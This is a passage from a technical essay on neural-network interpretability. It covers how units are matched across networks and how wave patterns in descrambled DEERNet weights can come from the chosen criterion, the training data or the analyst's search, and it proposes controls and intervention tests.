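Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, compare convolutional networks by finding the orthogonal matrix that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's (the Procrustes problem), which doesn't require their units to correspond. Like activation matching, this depends only on the matrix of inner products between the two sets of units. If the SVD of that matrix is UΣVᵀ, the best orthogonal matrix is UVᵀ (or its transpose, depending on which network is rotated), and its score is the sum of the singular values.

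For the three-by-three table above, the best rotation scores about 2.34 and the best permutation scores 2.2. The best rotation always scores at least as well as the best permutation, because permutations are a special case of rotations. The higher score alone is therefore not evidence that the networks differ by a rotation.

Guth and Ménard's test is more informative because they fit the rotation to the activations entering a layer and then use it to compare the layer's weights. They first found that the principal components of the spatial filters looked much the same across layers, filter sizes and datasets. This comparison needed no alignment because the positions within a filter already have an order. They then built a simplified VGG network that kept these spatial patterns fixed and learned only how to combine channels. For each layer, they computed the principal components of the units'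 weights and compared them between networks.

After alignment, the leading components were similar across networks with different random starts, and across networks trained on different data, such as two disjoint sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The similarity decreased in deeper layers, which have to adapt to particular labels. Networks trained on random labels learned components that resembled one another but had little in common with those learned from true labels, so alignment does not make every pair of networks similar.

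The principal components describe how all the weights in a layer vary together. Two layers can have the same components without sharing any units, just as two random samples from one population can have the same statistics without sharing a member. Guth and Ménard's result is therefore compatible with the many unmatched channels that Li and colleagues found. Guth and Ménard did not compare the two kinds of alignment, so their result does not show that permutations would have failed.

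Brown and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They ran a rotation test much like that of Godfrey and colleagues on another small convolutional network, but rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and the final error was about as high as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The choice of units therefore affects how well a network performs, even though separate training runs do not produce the same units. There may be many sets of units that work well, but a typical rotation of a good set is not one of them.

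### Giving units a fixed identity

Matching would be unnecessary if training always put the same feature on the same unit. Brown and colleagues partly achieved this by reusing the first two blocks of a trained ConvNeXt in a second network and training the rest from a new random start. The units of the two networks then correlated much more strongly.

Another approach is to make the units unequal from the start, for example by fixing some weights at different values in each unit. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not always work. Suppose one unit cannot use the first input and another cannot use the second, so they are formally no longer interchangeable. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, either unit can still compute anything the other can, with weights of the same size, so training does not favor one arrangement over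 the other.

Now suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first. A unit that can use only the second input needs a weight of 10 to reproduce the first, while the other unit needs a weight of 1. Weight decay therefore favours putting this feature on the unit that needs the smaller weight in every run. Bürgin and colleagues call the smallest weights that produce a function its realisation cost. They show that units keep consistent roles if swapping their features would raise this cost enough, which depends on both the data and the network's design.

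### What a match can support

A close match shows that a response recurs across networks. If two channels from networks trained from different random starts have a correlation near 1, and untrained networks do not match as well, the shared training conditions probably favour that response. An explanation of one channel can then serve as a hypothesis about its partner. A missing match is harder to interpret, because the same feature may be spread over several units of the other network.

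A match does not show what either unit does. Two channels that both respond to wheels and faces could match perfectly, but the correlation alone would not reveal what they respond to. Li and colleagues asked whether training reliably produces such mixed units or whether they are imperfect leftovers.

A match also does not show that two units compute their outputs in the same way. De Sousa Trias and colleagues compared two units within one VGG-16 layer. On the inputs they tested, the units' outputs had a cosine similarity of 1, but their weights had a cosine similarity of only −0.02. The preactivations were also less similar than the outputs, so ReLU had removed part of the difference. The two units could respond differently to inputs outside the test set.

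A match is more informative about function if the analyst knows how the two networks are related. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) matched convolutional networks with mirrored copies of themselves, in which every filter is flipped left to right. If channel 5 matches the mirrored version of channel 12, then channel 5 responds to an image roughly as channel 12 responds to its mirror image. In a VGG-11 trained to give the same output for an image and its reflection, almost every first-layer filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The twins were less exact in a network whose training data merely included flipped images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, merging a network with its mirrored copy gave a lower barrier than merging two separately trained networks. These matches identify pairs of channels related by reflection, but an analyst still has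 to examine the channels to learn which patterns they detect.

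## Does the pattern come from the network, the data or the criterion?

When Amey and colleagues saw a wave pattern in DEERNet's descrambled first layer, they took it as a sign that the layer converts frequencies. They then looked for further evidence, but the step from the picture to the mechanism has this form:

```
1.  The transformed weights show waves.
2.  They would not show waves unless the layer used waves.
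3.  So the layer uses waves.
```

Line 3 follows from the other two, and anyone can check line 1 by looking at the matrix. Line 2 is the weak point because waves can also appear if the criterion rewards them, if the data contain smooth signals, or if the analyst tried many arrangements and kept the most striking one.

Hidden units have no natural order, so waves along the matrix's hidden-unit axis must come from whatever ordered the units. Waves along an axis such as time can come from the data.

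### Waves from the criterion

With white inputs, the output directions of the descrambled weights are the Fourier modes in T, whatever the layer has learned. The proof does not assume training, so random weights give the same modes. With other inputs, the modes in T are still the principal components of the descrambled preactivations, because PU = TUᵀU = T.

The modes are waves only because D takes second differences on a ring. Sule and colleagues prove their convergence theorem for any square matrix D, so an analyst can choose one that produces other shapes. Wavelets, for example, are patterns that can be confined to part of a signal. The simplest set on four units is

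```
(1, 1, 1, 1)     (1, 1, −1, −1)     (1, −1, 0, 0)     (0, 0, 1, −1)
```

The four patterns, each scaled to length 1, form the columns of a matrix H. If D is diag(0, 1, 2, 3)·Hᵀ, the patterns score 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the best descrambler becomes HUᵀ.

Suppose a layer simply multiplies its four inputs by 4, 3, 2 and 1. With white inputs, the two criteria give

```
D takes second differences            D favours wavelets

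2    2.12    0       0.5              2    1.5    1.41    0
2    0       1.41   −0.5              2    1.5   −1.41    0
2   −2.12    0       0.5              2   −1.5    0       0.71
2    0      −1.41   −0.5              2   −1.5    0      −0.71
```

In both matrices, the columns have lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are the layer's gains, and each column corresponds to one input. The gains and input directions come from the network, and the shapes down the columns come from D. The layer neither works with waves, as the left matrix suggests, nor compares neighbouring units, as the right one suggests.

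Another of Amey and colleagues' criteria, the sum of the diagonal entries of PW, gives a third picture. For a square matrix W = UΣVᵀ, this sum is the trace of MΣ, where M = VᵀPU is orthogonal. No entry of M can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when M is the identity. Then P = VUᵀ, and the descrambled matrix is VΣVᵀ, whose output directions are the same as its input directions. In the example, this leaves the layer unchanged, so the picture is a plain diagonal.

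This matters for the sinusoids on the input side of DEERNet's second layer, because Amey and colleagues had smoothed that side of the matrix before interpreting them. The smoothing made sinusoids likely in all 100 of their networks, whatever the networks had learned. This weakens their suggestion that the network "apparently invented frequency-division multiplexing", a technique for sending several signals down one line at different frequencies.

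Amey and colleagues could reply that any rotation is a legitimate choice of coordinates. Well-chosen coordinates can make a picture easier to read without making it wrong. That is a good defence of the picture, but it does not support the claim that the coordinates came from the network.

Much of their account of the first layer still holds under a different criterion. A rotation preserves lengths, so PWx has the same length as Wx for every input x. If the raw layer responds weakly to constant signals and fast waves, every descrambled version will too. An analyst can therefore check for the notch at frequency zero and the low-pass filter by passing test waves through the raw weights.

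The cube-root curve is different because it relates input frequencies to output frequencies. At the exact optimum, an output frequency is little more than a rank. Frequency 0 holds the largest principal component of the preactivations, frequency 1 the next two, frequency 2 the two after that, and so on. The curve therefore shows how the components' input frequencies change with rank. That relation comes from the network and its data, but describing it as a conversion from one frequency to another depends on the choice of D.

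### Waves from the data

Principal components can be waves even when no signal oscillates. Take the block (1, 1, 0, 0) on a ring of four positions, along with its three shifted copies. Multiplying the values at each pair of positions and adding over the four inputs gives

```
2   1   0   1
1   2   1   0
0   1   2   1
1   0   1   2
```

This matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes, with eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 0. The eigenvectors are Fourier modes for any data whose statistics do not change when the signals shift along the ring, whatever task a network performs on them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) uses perturbation theory to relate principal components to Fourier modes for physical systems with this property.

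Principal components can oscillate even when the data do not lie on a ring. In 2023, the neuroscientist Shinn showed that this happens with smooth signals and with copies of one brief signal shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, call such patterns hallucinations. They explain that many different signals share similar low frequencies, so very different datasets can have similar components. Changing the method does not necessarily help. They cite evidence that jPCA, a PCA variant designed to find rotations in recordings of brain activity, can find rotations where there are none.

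Even a random walk can produce waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Random steps in such a space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the dot product of two positions comes almost entirely from the steps they share. For example, the positions after three and five steps share the first three, so if every step has length 1, their dot product is about 3. In general, the dot product depends only on the earlier of the two times, so the table of dot products is almost the same for every such walk. Its eigenvectors approach cosine waves as the walk gets longer.

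The first component then accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, and the second for about 15%. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined the principal components of the path that a model's weights take during training. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift. A smooth curve in a plot of principal components is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to learning, although the resemblance does not mean that training is random.

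### How data shape the weights of convolutional networks

Data can also produce wave patterns in the weights themselves. Convolutional networks trained on photographs are especially sensitive to low frequencies. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, attribute this to weight decay combined with the fact that most of the variance in photographs is at low frequencies.

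For a single linear layer trained with squared error, and with negligible correlation between different frequencies, the effect has a simple formula. If τ is the variance of the images at some frequency and λ the strength of the weight decay, the penalty multiplies the weight at that frequency by

```
1 / (1 + λ/τ)
```

With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with variance 1/9 keeps only 10%. The network becomes less sensitive to rare frequencies even if they would help with the task.

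Depth strengthens the effect. In the simplest linear case, with one channel, one output and L layers, weight decay acts like a penalty on the overall weight at each frequency raised to the power 2/L. With one layer, the weight is squared, so a weight of 1 on a single frequency gives a penalty of 1, while splitting it equally between two frequencies gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With four layers, the power is one half, so the single frequency still gives a penalty of 1, but the split gives about 1.41. Weight decay therefore pushes deep networks more strongly towards relying on a few frequencies that are strong in the data.

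Godfrey and colleagues tested this on nonlinear networks by changing the data. They trained some networks on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and others on copies with the low frequencies removed. They measured sensitivity as the change in a network's output when a faint wave of a given frequency is added to the image. VGG networks trained on ordinary images became less sensitive as frequency increased. In those trained on the filtered images, sensitivity was lowest near the cut-off and rose on either side. In ReLU networks with filters as large as the image, both extra depth and stronger weight decay brought the sensitivity closer to the statistics of the data.

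They also measured untrained networks, whose sensitivity was mostly about the same at every frequency. The exceptions were residual networks and the deeper VGGs for ImageNette. So for most designs, the trained pattern does not simply come from the architecture or the measurement method.

The theory does not explain why networks trained on the filtered images stayed somewhat sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images did not contain. Its predictions also failed for some networks with residual connections, and for networks trained with a contrastive objective, which trains them to place matching images close together rather than to predict labels.

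These results show that a pattern can come from both the network and the data. The sensitivity is a property of the trained network, since it describes how the output responds and does not depend on the order of the units. But its cause is largely the frequency content of the images. An analyst who finds such a pattern can say that the network responds mainly to low frequencies, but not that the task required it.

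### DEERNet and the physical kernel

Sule and colleagues ask whether the notch filter in DEERNet's first layer is a property of the weights or an artefact of D or the training data. To find out, they predict what the input directions of the weights should be.

They treat DEERNet as a linear network that recovers a signal from noisy measurements, the case that approximately meets the conditions of Theorem 4. Each input x is then Kz plus white noise, where z is the distance distribution and K is the physical kernel, the matrix that turns distances into a signal. The theorem predicts that the input directions of the first layer's weights will match the output directions of K.

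Both sets of directions, each scaled by its own gains, show the same cubic streaks in their Fourier images. Sule and colleagues conclude that this match validates the interpretation of part of the first layer as a notch filter. They also suggest that the layer acts as a pseudo-inverse of K, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

The comparison deals well with the concern about D, because the input directions come from an SVD of the raw weights and the smoothness criterion cannot have produced the streaks. Random weights would also have random input directions, so the pattern must come from training.

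It does much less to rule out the data as the source. The prediction depends on these directions being the principal components of the training signals, so we would expect a match if the pattern came from the data. Sule and colleagues say that the descrambled first layer "reflects the data" in their linear model.

Amey and colleagues also conclude more about the notch than their test supports. They believe it removes the background of a recording, but the model x = Kz plus noise has no background, so a match in the cubic streaks doesn't show whether the layer learned to remove one. Measuring the raw layer's response to a constant signal would test this more directly.

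The suggestion about the pseudo-inverse has a similar problem, because the pseudo-inverse and transpose of K have the same input directions and differ only in their gains. If K has gains 4 and 1, its pseudo-inverse has gains ¼ and 1, while its transpose has gains 4 and 1. Because Sule and colleagues scaled each set of directions by its own gains, the similarity of the images fits the transpose better, if anything. The full network could still invert K, since the second layer can supply the remaining gains. Sule and colleagues also judged the similarity only by eye.

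A better test would be to train the same network on the same signals for another task, such as removing the noise from each signal. If the cubic streaks remained, the signals would be enough to explain them; otherwise, the streaks would depend at least partly on the task of recovering distances. Guth and Ménard made a comparable change in image networks by randomising the labels, and the networks learned clearly different components.

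### Untrained networks

Descrambling an untrained layer would test the criterion and the data at once. Suppose the weights are a random rotation R and the inputs have principal components V. Layers that differ only by a rotation have the same descrambled weights, so R cancels and every random rotation gives the same picture:

```
PW  =  TVᵀ
```

One side of the descrambled matrix comes from D and the other from the data. With the shifted blocks as inputs, V can be the same set of waves as T, which makes the matrix the identity. An analyst might conclude that the layer had learned to pass each position to its own unit, although it had learned nothing.

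If the inputs are recordings over time whose components are waves, the untrained layer will pair output frequencies with input frequencies in an orderly way. This might produce part of the curve seen in DEERNet, but not all of it, because a rotation has equal gains, so it cannot weaken some frequencies more than others. Independent random weights have unequal gains, but there is no particular reason for them to suppress constant signals.

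Both groups present results only for trained versions of DEERNet. An untrained network would be a quick control to add, since Amey and colleagues say that training one of these networks takes ten minutes, and the control would skip that step. The groups could look for features that appear in the trained picture but not in the untrained one, or compare how strongly each picture follows the cubic curve.

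Other interpretability methods need the same control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language networks with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained networks, probably because random weights still pass on much of the structure in the text. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature. Similarly, Brown and colleagues' matched units could correlate even in untrained networks.

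### Patterns from the search

Sorting units can produce a smooth pattern even from random numbers. Suppose five units respond to an image with strengths 7, 2, 9, 4 and 5. Sorting them gives 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, which rises steadily, as any sorted numbers would. Keeping the units in that order for a second image tests whether the pattern is more than a result of sorting. If the responses to the two images are unrelated, the chance that the second set also rises steadily is 1 in 5!, or 1 in 120.

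The same problem arises when an analyst looks through many units for one that fits a description. Suppose an experiment has eight periods, each randomly assigned one of two conditions, and a unit's activity in each period is randomly high or low. The chance that high activity coincides with the same condition in all eight periods, and low activity with the other, is 2 in 256, counting either pairing. Among 500 independent units, the chance that at least one fits this pattern is about 98%.

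Slowly changing signals make this worse. *Nonsense Correlations in Neuroscience* (2020) describes simulated neurons whose activity shifted at random times, with added noise that also changed slowly. A second variable switched back and forth independently of the neurons. Their activity still predicted the variable accurately, because a few neurons happened to shift at about the times it switched.

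Testing predictions on held-out data is a good safeguard only if those data are independent of the data used for fitting. If the analyst holds out random moments from a slowly changing recording, each one has close neighbours among the moments used for fitting, so an accidental match can reappear in the held-out data. Holding out whole recordings avoids this. For an image network, the analyst can choose the order using one set of images and test it on another or, better still, test a prediction about something the sorting did not use. The checks with branched networks and rotated images tested predictions of this second kind for InceptionV1.

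A shuffled dataset can show how good a score the search finds by chance, provided the analyst repeats the entire search on it. But shuffling the time points of each signal independently destroys its smoothness, so a smooth signal will score better than its shuffled version even if it contains no regular oscillation. A fairer comparison would use artificial signals that are as smooth as the real ones but lack the property being tested.

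Even random data with no preferred direction have a largest principal component in a finite sample. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the measured variances can decrease from one component to the next even when the true variances are all equal, because principal component analysis sorts them. An analyst should therefore compare the largest component with the largest one in comparable random data, rather than the average one.

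Descrambling is less prone to this problem than visual inspection, because the analyst chooses the criterion before the calculation and the exact optimum is known. The risk returns if the analyst tries several criteria, such as smoothness and periodicity, and reports only the one that gives the clearest picture.

### Confirmation by intervention

An analyst can sometimes test a mechanism by changing the network and checking whether its output changes as predicted. A well-known case involving Fourier modes is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, which Sule and colleagues cite for linking parts of a network to a Fourier transform.

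The network was a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 7 + 8 gives 3. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number by the sines and cosines of a few angles, then combines them using identities such as

```
cos(A + B)  =  cos A cos B  −  sin A sin B
```

Adding two numbers thus becomes adding two rotations. Most of the structure lay in five frequencies. The order of the numbers around the clock face comes from the task, and the Fourier transform was fixed in advance, not fitted to the weights. It would spread random weights over all frequencies, so the concentration in a few was already informative.

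They then removed individual frequencies from the network's computation. Performance dropped when they removed one of the five, but not when they removed any other frequency. This is stronger evidence than the picture alone that the network uses those five frequencies.

The same kind of test cannot confirm the waves that descrambling creates along hidden units. Suppose we remove the kth wave from the descrambled preactivations and then undo the descrambling. With tₖ for the wave and uₖ for the principal component paired with it, the whole operation is

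```
Pᵀ (I − tₖtₖᵀ) P  =  I − uₖuₖᵀ
```

The wave cancels out, so we have only removed the kth principal component. Using wavelets instead would change the network in exactly the same way. In the layer that multiplies its inputs by 4, 3, 2 and 1, removing either the second wave or the second wavelet sets the second unit to zero. A drop in performance would show that the component matters, but not whether the network represents it as a wave.

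Changing the input is more useful, because time has an order that does not depend on the criterion. If DEERNet filters out backgrounds and fast noise, adding a constant or a fast wave to a recording should hardly change the distances it returns, while adding a wave within the band should change them more. Unlike Amey and colleagues' replica, this would test the network itself.
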